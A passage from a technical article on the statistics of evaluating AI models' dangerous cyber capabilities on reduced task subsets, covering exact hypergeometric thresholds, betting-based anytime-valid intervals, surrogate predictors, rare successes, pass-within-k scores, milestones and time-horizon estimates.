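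That may be enough to justify running the remaining tasks, but it doesn't show whether the new model scores above 20 per cent, and Ndzomga warns against using the reduced benchmarks for claims about absolute capability. His filter may also leave too few tasks on a suite as hard as this one. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four of its 65 tasks in the middle range of difficulty, and the filter didn't work there.

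## Intervals that hold even if the surrogate is wrong

Newer source models and similarity checks make a surrogate's predictions more reliable, but the evaluator still has to assume that the new model isn't too different from the source models. Drawing tasks at random removes the need for that assumption. The interval's guarantee comes from the random draw, so it is the same for a weak model, a strong one, or one that solves tasks no earlier model could.

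A model-based interval relies on the surrogate's assumptions being right ("model" here means a statistical model). A Gaussian process needs a suitable kernel, and item response theory needs fitted difficulties that apply to the new AI model. A design-based interval instead treats the AI model's result on each of the 200 hacking tasks as fixed but unknown, so only the choice of tasks is random. The evaluator makes that choice with a random number generator and so knows its probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues define the coverage of their intervals this way, holding the outcomes fixed and averaging only over which questions the method selects.

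The strong model from the extrapolation example would solve 68 of the 200 tasks, including 18 that every source model had failed. The regression predicted 50 no matter how many tasks the evaluator ran. A random sample of 40 tasks would contain 13.6 of the 68 on average, and three or fewer in only about one in 46,000 draws. The source models' failures on the 18 tasks don't affect these odds, because the draw doesn't depend on the source models' results.

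### The calculation at the alarm threshold

Suppose the evaluator runs 40 tasks chosen at random from a suite of 200 and wants to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model would solve fewer than 20 per cent of the suite. To find how few successes would justify that claim, the evaluator can consider a model that would solve exactly 40 of the 200 tasks, just enough to reach the alarm threshold, and calculate how often that model would have so few successes by chance.

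There are about $2\times10^{42}$ possible sets of 40 tasks, all equally likely. The share of them that contain exactly $x$ of the 40 solvable tasks is

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{40}{x}\binom{160}{40-x}}{\binom{200}{40}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to pick $x$ solvable tasks times the number of ways to pick the other $40-x$ from the 160 unsolvable ones. The denominator is the number of possible sets of 40 tasks.

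| Tasks solved out of 40 | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| 3 | 1.36% | 1.77% |
| 4 | 3.75% | 5.52% |

A model that could solve exactly 40 of the 200 tasks would solve three or fewer of the 40 sampled tasks with probability 0.018, and four or fewer with probability 0.055. The evaluator can therefore clear a model that solves at most three of the sampled tasks, but not one that solves four. A model that could solve more than 40 of the 200 would be even less likely to solve three or fewer, so the chance of wrongly clearing a model at or above the threshold is at most 0.018.

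The 95 per cent means that an evaluator who always follows the rule will clear at most 5 per cent of the models that are at or above the threshold. The probability that a model that passes is below the threshold need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common dangerous models are.

The same calculation gives an upper limit for any result. After three successes, the evaluator can rule out that more than 34 tasks (17 per cent of the suite) are solvable. After six successes, the result in the original example, the limit is 52 (26 per cent).

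The rule often fails to clear harmless models. A model that would solve 20 of the 200 tasks, half the threshold, passes only about 40 per cent of the time, by solving three or fewer of a random 40. A model that would solve ten tasks passes 88 per cent of the time. A failure to pass is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and often just a reason to run more tasks.

### Adding trial noise

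The calculation left out trial noise by assuming that the model either can or can't solve each task. This doesn't matter for the score of a single full run. If all 200 attempts had already been run and the evaluator looked at 40 of the results at random, the 200 results would be fixed, so the calculation would apply to them exactly. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) make the same argument formally in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and their guarantee holds for both the realised score and the average underlying chance of success.

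An evaluator might care more about the average score over many full runs than the score on a single run. Variation between runs then adds noise, which is greatest when every task has the same chance of success. If that chance is 20 per cent, the model solves three or fewer of 40 tasks with probability 0.028 instead of 0.018. This is still below 0.05, so the limit of three does not change.

Repeating attempts reduces trial noise but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second attempt at every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. No number of attempts can cut the variance by more than two thirds.

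### Normal approximations and grouped tasks

Most published error bars, like the usual two-standard-error interval, rely on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated models with success rates between 0 and 100 per cent, gave each one 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Nominal 95 per cent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 per cent.

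Part of the problem is that the evaluator estimates the standard error from the same few results. As with the bootstrap, a model that fails all 40 tasks gets an interval with no width, although the exact calculation still allows it up to 12 solvable tasks. The normal approximation is also poor in the tails, which matter most at high confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the exact rule clears a model only if it solves two tasks or fewer. The normal approximation would also clear a model that solved four, because it puts the upper limit just under 20 per cent. A model at the threshold solves four or fewer 5.5 per cent of the time, which is more than five times the nominal error rate of 1 per cent.

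Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend two easy replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They are less keen on the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact but usually wider than necessary. Clopper-Pearson is the counterpart of the calculation above for an unlimited supply of tasks. Its extra width seems acceptable when the main worry is clearing a dangerous model by mistake.

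Groups of related tasks can also make an ordinary interval too narrow. Several questions may be about the same passage of text, or several hacking tasks may use the same simulated network, and a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the others. For $n$ items in groups, Miller recommends the clustered standard error

$$\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}$$

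where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The sum is large when scores in the same group tend to be above or below average together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that repeats each of 250 questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

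Miller's advice assumes that the questions are a sample from an unlimited population, so it doesn't always apply to a fixed suite. If the evaluator draws 40 hacking tasks individually, the threshold calculation is valid even if the tasks fall into groups. The calculation counts sets of tasks, and that count doesn't depend on whether some tasks resemble each other. Groups matter if the evaluator wants to generalise to tasks outside the suite, or draws whole groups to avoid setting up as many networks.

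Suppose the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five, and the evaluator draws eight groups at random and runs all 40 of their tasks. In the worst case, the model solves either all five tasks in a group or none, so the evaluator has only eight independent results. A model that would solve eight of the 40 groups, and so 40 of the 200 tasks, has a 13.7 per cent chance of failing every task in the sample. Even 40 failures out of 40 would therefore not be enough to rule out such a model. The clustered formula helps little with so few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found that it too gives poor coverage in small samples.

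### How a surrogate can help safely

The limit of three successes uses no information about the tasks, and a good surrogate could add some. The corrected estimates described earlier use that information without introducing bias, as long as the evaluator fixes the predictor in advance.

The usual interval around a corrected estimate also relies on a normal approximation, which a very good surrogate can make worse. Suppose the surrogate wrongly predicts that the model will fail six tasks and is right about all the others. About a quarter of random samples of 40 contain none of the six. In those samples the surrogate appears to make no errors, so the interval has zero width, and the estimate is 3 points too low. An evaluator with only 40 results needs a method that uses the surrogate without depending on a large sample.

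### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

The exact calculation holds only if the number of tasks is chosen beforehand. Agent runs often finish one at a time, and an evaluator who has seen 20 failures in a row will be tempted to stop. But each extra look at the results raises the chance of getting a reassuring one by luck.

Suppose the evaluator runs random tasks one by one, repeats the calculation after each result, and clears the model as soon as the probability is 5 per cent or less. That happens if the model solves none of the first 13 tasks, at most one of the first 21, at most two of the first 28, or at most three of the first 35. A model that would solve exactly 40 of the 200 tasks meets at least one of these conditions 10.6 per cent of the time. This is twice the intended error rate and six times the rate for a single check after 40 tasks.

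An anytime-valid interval lets the evaluator look after every result and stop for any reason. At a level of 95 per cent, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the interval will ever exclude the true score during the evaluation. The most common way to build one is to treat the evaluation as a series of bets, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

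A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 dollar and, before each random task, bets that the model will fail it. The odds are fair if the model can solve exactly 40 of the 200 tasks. In that case the model has an 80 per cent chance of failing the first task, so a winning bet on it pays 25 cents for each dollar staked. If the gambler stakes 50 cents, they will have 1.125 dollars if the model fails and 50 cents if it succeeds.

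The odds change a little as the tasks run out. After $t$ tasks with $s$ successes, the share of solvable tasks among the rest would be

$$m=\frac{40-s}{200-t}$$

The next failure multiplies the gambler's money by $1+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$ and the next success halves it.

If the model can solve exactly 40 tasks, every bet is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 dollar. If it can solve more, betting on failure loses money on average. Either way, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The evaluator can therefore clear the model as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars, and will wrongly clear a model at or above the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time.

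With these stakes, the gambler reaches 20 dollars after 24 failures in a row, so testing a model that can solve none of the tasks takes 24 runs instead of 40. After 40 tasks, the gambler has more than 20 dollars if the model has solved at most two. If the evaluator planned to check the results only once, after all 40 tasks, the limit would be three, so being able to stop early lowers it by about one success. Staking everything each time would reach 20 dollars after 13 failures, but a single success would leave the gambler with nothing. The guarantee holds for any stakes, as long as the gambler sets each one before seeing the result.

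To get an interval, the evaluator imagines a gambler betting against each possible full-suite score and keeps the scores whose gamblers haven't yet reached 20 dollars. Item scores don't have to be pass or fail, so the method also works for success rates over several attempts. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses similar bets to keep a leaderboard valid as results come in.

A surrogate can improve the bets. Instead of betting on the raw result of each task, the gambler can bet on a corrected estimate of the full-suite score, recalculated after each draw. This estimate equals the true score on average, even if the surrogate is wrong. If the surrogate is accurate, the estimates lie close to the true score, and a gambler betting that a weak model is below 20 per cent makes money quickly. If the surrogate is bad, the estimates are scattered and the gambler makes money slowly or not at all.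 A bad surrogate can therefore make the evaluator run more tasks before clearing a model, but it can't make it profitable on average to bet that a dangerous model is below 20 per cent.

### How the methods performed

*CELEUS* (2026) combines these ideas. It bets on corrected values, favours items on which the surrogate is predicted to be wrong, and stops when the interval is narrow enough. It requires bounded scores and surrogate predictions that stay fixed, and it gives every remaining item at least 40 per cent of its chance of selection under uniform sampling. The tests covered six pairings of a small surrogate with a much larger target. The table shows the median number of labels needed for a 95 per cent interval 5 points wide. In AG News, the task is to identify the topic of a news story.

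| | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items available | 68,221 | 115,700 | 127,600 |
| Standard betting interval, random items | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS interval, random items, no surrogate | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| CELEUS interval, chosen items and surrogate | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54 to 62 per cent fewer labels than the standard betting interval. Most of that reduction came from constructing the interval better, since the version without a surrogate or chosen items already used 37 to 46 per cent fewer. In a separate test on simulated data, the final interval missed the true value 2.1 per cent of the time, within the allowed 5 per cent. An older method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1 per cent of the time. *CELEUS* attributes Cer-Eval's high miss rate to using the same results both to group the items and to calculate the interval.

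These savings would be hard to achieve in a dangerous-capability evaluation. CELEUS first runs the target on every item and saves only on grading the answers, but in an agent suite the runs are the expensive part. The intervals also took thousands of labels. On a 200-task suite, if a model solves 15 per cent of the tasks, even an ordinary interval 5 points wide would require about 160 of the 200.

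Hsu and Shekhar studied a setting closer to the evaluator's, where running the new model is the main expense and predictions come from past models' results. They compared betting with a related method that uses the predictions more directly, and tried several rules for choosing the next question. Their new models were simulated, with average success rates from 16 to 94 per cent on 500 questions. Intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model was unlike the past ones, though betting was less affected than the other method. No selection rule was best everywhere, but betting with plain random sampling was competitive in all five settings, which is encouraging for an evaluator with no good surrogate.

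Uneven sampling can slow the betting method down, because the gambler has to keep every bet small enough not to go broke when an unlikely question, which carries a large weight, is drawn. By Hsu and Shekhar's formula, if the least likely question is a tenth as likely to be drawn as it would be under equal sampling, the largest safe bet that the score is below 20 per cent is a sixth as large.

Measured coverage was at or above 95 per cent in most cases and slightly below in a few. But Hsu and Shekhar ran only 16 evaluations in each setting with learned predictions, so a single miss would lower measured coverage to 94 per cent. They also tracked a grid of candidate scores instead of every possible score, and they warn that this shortcut isn't valid in general. The case for their intervals therefore rests on the proof, which covers the version without the shortcut.

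Wu and colleagues have much stronger evidence on coverage. Their method, factorized active querying, matched random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions. They built the surrogate from the older 2,200 of their models, tested the method on the newer 2,200, and repeated each evaluation 100 times. Coverage was close to the nominal 95 per cent, and fell short by less than a percentage point with the smallest samples. They also checked coverage model by model on one of their two collections of benchmarks, and it did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy. If the surrogate predicted the newer models poorly, that could only widen the intervals.

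The savings depended on the past results. When only 0.1 per cent of them were available, the method slightly outperformed the best simpler method at most sample sizes but had no advantage at the two largest. On GPQA, with no past results for that benchmark, the method did as well as random sampling with at most 1.32 times as many questions.

Their guarantee has two limitations for a small suite. The evaluator has to fix the number of questions in advance and can't stop early, and the interval is a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Their smallest samples had roughly 240 to 300 questions. Wu and colleagues also calculated the interval that a standard inequality would guarantee without the approximation. With 1,200 questions, it would extend 157 percentage points to each side of the estimate, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100.

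For 40 runs out of 200, the exact limit of three successes is therefore hard to beat. An evaluator who wants to stop early can use betting with equal chances, and can add a surrogate if they have good reason to expect it to help. Early stopping saves the most runs when the model is far from the threshold. Ling and colleagues note that comparing two closely matched models can take almost the full benchmark. The same is true of testing a model that would solve 19 per cent of the tasks.

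### Conditions for the guarantee

The evaluator has to fix the suite before drawing the sample. If they discard a task as faulty after seeing the model solve it, the remaining results no longer come from a random sample of a fixed list. A guarantee about the suite doesn't extend to hacking in general. CELEUS can cover a wider population by adding an allowance that depends on the size of the suite, but only if the items are independent random draws from that population. With its default settings and 200 tasks, the allowance would be 10.5 points on each side, even if the model had been run on every task.

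The evaluator also has to know each task's chance of selection, and none can be zero. Crashed runs are a common reason for losing track of these chances. If the evaluator replaces every crashed task with another one, tasks that are difficult to run become less likely to count, and they may be the most demanding ones. Counting a crash as a success is safe when the aim is to clear a model. The evaluator must also draw the sample only once. Drawing five separate samples and reporting the lowest result would clear a model at the threshold 8.5 per cent of the time instead of 1.8 per cent. While the model is still in training, the developer shouldn't know which tasks will be drawn.

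The protocol has to stay the same throughout. If the evaluator raises the token cap halfway through, the sample mixes results from two protocols that can have different full-suite scores. An interval can also be valid for a protocol that gives the model too little time to show what it can do.

Finally, each of these intervals is for an average. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which looks for narrow intervals on a fixed budget, warns against treating its efficiency estimates as safety guarantees or as evidence that unobserved failures did not occur. In the hacking suite, a random sample of 40 tasks has an 80 per cent chance of leaving out any particular task, so a model could pass the threshold test comfortably and still be able to solve the task that worries the evaluator most.

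## Small suites, rare successes and scores that are not averages

Researchers have tested most of these methods on sets of thousands of questions that a model can answer quickly, but a dangerous-capability suite may have only a few dozen tasks. Each task is a long agent run that the evaluator repeats several times, and few earlier models will have full results from a comparable harness. The result that matters is often not the average score.

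The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) has a good example of such data. In its cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 easier hacking tasks of InterCode. At ten attempts per task, one pass through both suites took 1,190 attempts per model, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its attempts on InterCode but only 10.5 per cent on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5 per cent on InterCode and 8.2 per cent on Cybench.

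Shortening a suite this small saves little. Suppose a model always solves four of Cybench's 40 tasks and always fails the rest, so its true score is 10 per cent. An estimate from ten random tasks would have a standard error of 8.3 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points, the value of a single task, would take 32 of the 40 tasks. Cutting attempts is more promising, at least for estimating the average score. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

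Two models are also far too few to train a cross-model predictor. The institutes ran both models at several temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) and with other prompts and tools, which adds rows to the results table. But changing the prompts and tools had no significant effect, so those rows nearly duplicate the first two.

Some tasks that look hard are broken. Both models failed InterCode's Task 7 in all ten attempts. In the transcript that the institutes examined, the agent tried to download a file, but its virtual machine could not find the address, although the file opened in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. A surrogate trained on these results would rate Task 7 as extremely difficult and would still predict failure after someone repaired the connection.

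### Success on any of the hardest tasks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cyber thresholds of several AI developers. Most of these thresholds describe something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and give no success rate. Meta's is stricter in one respect, because the model must be able to do such things reliably. For the other developers, one success on the right task might be enough to meet the threshold.

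An average can easily hide a rare success. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks, against 51 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involve fixing real vulnerabilities. The model ranked in the middle of the leaderboard, solving 19 per cent of the tasks securely, but it solved four that no earlier model had. A random sample of 40 of those tasks would have had a 41 per cent chance of missing all four.

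Let $H$ be the set of hardest tasks, and let $x_j$ be 1 if the model solves task $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

$$A=\max_{j\in H}x_j$$

which is 1 if the model solves any of them. A single genuine success in a subset settles the question. If the subset contains no successes, the answer depends on how likely it was to miss them. When the model can solve $K$ of the suite's $N$ tasks, a random sample of $n$ misses all of them with probability

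$$\binom{N-K}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

If 5 of 200 tasks are solvable, a random sample of 40 misses all five with probability 0.32. The evaluator would have to run 90 tasks to bring that probability below 0.05. If only one task is solvable, the evaluator would have to run 191.

A surrogate makes the problem worse if every source model failed those five tasks, because it will predict that the target fails them too. Its estimate of the full-suite score might be only 2.5 points too low, a small error by the standards of this literature, but it would still be wrong about whether the target can solve any of them.

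The old results can still help the evaluator choose which tasks to run. Suppose the five solvable tasks are among the 60 that every source model failed. If the evaluator uses 25 of the 40 runs on a random sample of those 60, the chance of missing all five falls from 32 per cent to 6 per cent. The other 15 runs can go to a random sample of the remaining 140 tasks. Weighting each group's average score by the group's size then gives an unbiased estimate of the full-suite score.

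These figures assume that a model always succeeds on a task it can solve. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent solved none of 83 tasks in eight runs each. Modified versions of the agent then solved seven of the 83 at least once in another eight runs per task. The paper attributes these successes to chance and not to the modifications, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight runs 43 per cent of the time. With more attempts, a source model could therefore probably have solved some of the tasks that "every source model failed".

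An evaluator looking for any success should generally spread attempts across many tasks rather than repeat a few. Suppose five of 200 tasks are solvable, the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of those five per attempt, and the budget is 400 attempts. Two attempts at each of the 200 tasks give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts at each of 40 randomly chosen tasks give only about a 50 per cent chance.

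### Learning where rare events happen

Researchers who measure very rare failures have a similar problem. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 per cent takes roughly ten million random runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of runs by learning which inputs cause failures. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. Their method first samples versions at random and notes which names and numbers appear in the failures. It then samples those more often and repeats the process. Finally, it corrects for the uneven sampling with

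$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in F} w(z)$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $F$ is the list of sampled versions that the model failed, and the weight $w(z)$ is the original probability of drawing version $z$ divided by the learned one. This is the same idea as weighting hacking tasks by their chance of selection.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. The method worked because failures were concentrated. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, was tested on one problem, about 82 per cent of its failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

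The same method could be used to search for rare capabilities by targeting successes instead of failures, but the conditions are much less favourable. A suite of 200 different hacking tasks doesn't provide 100,000 versions of one question to sample from, and each run costs far more. The sampling probabilities also stay the same if a round finds no failures, so an evaluator who has not yet seen a success would get no guidance on where to find one. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem that had too few failures to measure.

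Related methods can also give false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that methods that search over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest events, so their estimates fall to zero. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the learned probabilities can be too low in part of the region where the events occur. An event sampled from that part gets a very large weight, which can make the estimate useless, as with the hacking tasks that had a 2 per cent chance of running.

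OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Similar caution applies when a model has no successes, because even on a single task, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

### Success within k attempts

An attacker who can tell whether an exploit has worked can keep trying until it does. Evaluators therefore often count a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, as Meta did with ten. If $p_j$ is the chance of success per attempt on task $j$, the expected full-suite score becomes

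$$S_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-(1-p_j)^k\right)$$

This is still an average over tasks, so if each task in a random subset gets all $k$ attempts, the subset can estimate it as well as any other average, and the threshold calculation doesn't change.

Models with the same average success rate can differ widely on this score. A model that always solves the same four of 40 tasks and never solves the rest has an average of 10 per cent, as does a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving each task. Within ten attempts, the first solves 10 per cent of the tasks and the second about 65 per cent. Models often solve a task in some attempts but not in others. On InterCode, the joint exercise found that Model F did so on 45 of the 79 tasks and Model E on 39.

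A surrogate that predicts the ordinary success rate well may therefore predict $S_k$ badly. If it predicts a 1 per cent chance of success on a task where the true chance is 7 per cent, the error is only 6 points. For at least one success in ten attempts, the predicted chance is about 10 per cent and the true chance is about 52 per cent, an error of 42 points. Tasks that the model nearly always fails contribute most to this kind of error, and a surrogate trained on weaker models has the least information about those tasks.

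Fewer attempts per task are also a bigger problem here than they are for the ordinary average. If the evaluator has made $n$ attempts, at least as many as $k$, and $c$ of them succeeded, then

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within $k$. With only five attempts, no such estimate exists for $k=10$, so the evaluator has to assume something about how success rates vary between tasks. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for $S_k$ doesn't solve the problem. For a task with a 10 per cent chance per attempt, doing this with ten attempts gives 49 per cent on average, when the true chance is 65.

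### Milestones

A long task usually has intermediate steps, and evaluators can record how far the model gets. If $R_{jm}$ is 1 when the model reaches milestone $m$ on task $j$, the share of tasks on which it gets that far is

$$G_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{jm}$$

A random subset of tasks is enough to estimate each of these shares, but not to reliably identify the furthest milestone the model reaches across all tasks, because the model could reach that milestone only on a single task outside the subset.

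Milestones are especially useful where complete successes are rare. *Cybench* (2024) tested eight models, which failed most of its tasks. With credit for subtasks, 58.8 per cent of model-task pairs scored above zero. Partial scores like these let a surrogate learn from tasks that no source model finished. If some source models completed three of a task's five steps and others completed none, the surrogate can learn which results on other tasks are associated with getting further on this one.

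The remaining steps may still need a different skill. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 920 real vulnerabilities in which an agent has to find the flaw, write an input that triggers it, and then repair the code. Agents were good at the repairs but struggled with the first two steps. An evaluator who assumed every step was equally hard would misjudge how close the agents were to completing the whole task.

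Partial progress can also make rare successes easier to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activity to estimate which unfinished outputs are more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift sampling towards them. Their method doesn't have to learn a separate sampling distribution.

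Milestones could play that role for a hacking agent. Suppose a task has three steps, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance at each step once it has completed the one before. Its chance of finishing the task is

$$p=p_1\,p_{2\mid 1}\,p_{3\mid 2}=0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

Even 1,000 complete attempts would produce no successes 37 per cent of the time. An evaluator who saved the state of the environment at each milestone could instead estimate the three chances separately, with perhaps 100 attempts at each step. The estimate would depend on which saved states the later attempts started from, so the evaluator would want to use several. Published evidence has not established this method for agents, so it is only a suggestion.

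### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Length here means the time that a skilled person needs. The time horizon $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and it comes from fitting the curve

$$P_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_j)}}$$

where $t_j$ is the human time for task $j$ and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and $\beta=0.6$, the model has a 50 per cent chance on a one-hour task, 35 per cent on a two-hour task and 14 per cent on an eight-hour task.

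A subset can recover this score better than most other scores, because the horizon does not depend on the mix of task lengths in the suite. An evaluator who ran only the shortest tasks would badly overestimate the average score, but the curve accounts for task length. The evaluator can therefore choose tasks near the expected horizon, where the results are most informative. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work in which the difficulty estimated by item response theory rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so an adaptive test that estimates ability can also give a horizon.

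The estimate will still be fairly rough. If all 40 tasks are exactly as long as the horizon and $\beta$ is 0.6, the standard error is about half a doubling, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about half the estimated horizon to twice it. That calculation treats $\beta$ as known and the curve as correct. If the evaluator chose tasks that were unusually easy for their length, the estimated horizon would be too long. If the model solved nearly every task in the suite, even the longest ones, the results would give hardly any indication of how long the horizon could be.

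The horizon also predicts rare successes poorly. A model with a one-hour horizon on the curve above would solve, on average, about three of 20 eight-hour tasks. An evaluator worried about one of those three would get little warning from the one-hour figure.

### Predicting and comparing agents

Ge and colleagues can predict an agent's result on a particular task quite accurately if both its AI model and its harness are familiar. They add the ability of the model, $\theta_m$, to the ability of the harness, $\theta_s$, and subtract the task's difficulty $b_j$:

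$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-b_j)}}$$

The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, using pairings of model and harness that were missing from the training data. Given a random success and a random failure, it assigned the success a higher probability 93 per cent of the time. The figure was 85 per cent when the prediction was simply each task's average success rate among other agents.

They also used the predicted ability as the starting point for an adaptive test of 30 such pairings. Before any tasks were run, the prediction was off by an average of 0.79 on the ability scale. If the true chance of success on a task is 20 per cent, an error of that size would give a prediction of 10 or 36 per cent. Random testing with a vague starting point needed about ten tasks to match the prediction's accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods had converged, so an evaluator with the budget in the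 hacking example would gain very little, even with a familiar AI model.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examines how much of a benchmark is needed to decide which of two agents is better. Huang revealed the tasks from completed runs in many orders and checked when a partial run would have led to the same decision as the full one. A partial run was sufficient if it met three conditions over all the comparisons: at most 5 per cent wrong decisions in each direction, at most 5 per cent made without covering the required groups of tasks, and at most 25 per cent left undecided.

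| | Tasks in the full benchmark | Share needed to tell which agent is better |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | More than 95% |

Undecided comparisons were a bigger obstacle than wrong decisions. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong decisions within the limit, but it left 94 per cent of the comparisons undecided. Some of the difficulty came from Huang's strict rule for covering each software project in proportion to its size. When the rule allowed one task fewer per project, SWE-bench Lite needed 75 per cent of its tasks. Asking whether one agent was more than 10 points better, instead of just better, reduced the share needed for SWE-bench Lite to 35 per cent.

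Percentages from large benchmarks are misleading for small suites. The two lowest figures in the table correspond to about 88 tasks on AppWorld and 70 on tau-bench, and Cybench has only 40 tasks, fewer than either.

Huang also tested running the cheapest tasks first. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5 per cent of the cost but never covered all three areas of customer service adequately, and it led to several wrong decisions. In a hacking suite, the cheapest tasks would probably be the short ones, so this method would leave out the long attacks that matter most.

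### A 200-task subset of CyberGym

The clearest practical example of a shortened cyber evaluation comes from a team training its own models. CyberGym gives an agent the source code of a real program and a description of a known flaw. The agent must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, chose 200 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks for routine testing. On four models, the success rates on the subset and the full suite differed by less than one percentage point.

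GPT-5.6 Sol first described every task by features such as programming language, the type of flaw and the part of the program under attack. These descriptions left out all scores and records of earlier runs. Rather than draw tasks at random, the team then selected ones that covered as many features as possible while preserving the distribution of outcomes within each family of tasks. Twelve final swaps improved the worst matches without changing the balance of families or scores.

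So the results of earlier runs influenced the selection, and Li and colleagues do not say which models produced them. If they came from the same four models, the selection partly explains the close agreement, because a subset balanced on a model's outcomes will tend to reproduce that model's score. If they came from other models, the agreement is impressive. For a model that solves 80 per cent of the tasks, a random 200 would come within one point of the full result only about 30 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, all four scores would be that close less than 1 per cent of the time, though testing the models on the same tasks would make this somewhat more likely.

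Two of the four models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, are versions of the same model, so the evidence is thinner than the number suggests. The check includes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the three models the team started from, but none of the trained versions whose progress the team tracked with the subset. Li and colleagues kept the full suite for final reporting and for recalibrating the subset from time to time, which seems right.

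Differences in test conditions can matter more than the choice of tasks. The team's full-suite result for GLM-5.3 was 80.6 per cent. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports 85.3 per cent for the same model on the same 1,507 tasks, with one attempt at each and a four-hour limit. This 4.7-point gap is several times the difference between the subset and the full suite, so a subset calibrated under one protocol may give substantially wrong estimates under another.

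CyberGym's developers also recommend a subset of ten tasks, which mixes flaws that leading agents usually reproduce with ones they rarely do. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used it to compare 12 configurations with three trials each. This took about 100 hours of computing, and the full suite would have taken around a hundred times as long. The subset is a sensible choice for comparing agents, but its average does not estimate the full-suite score because it mostly reflects how many easy and hard tasks the developers included.

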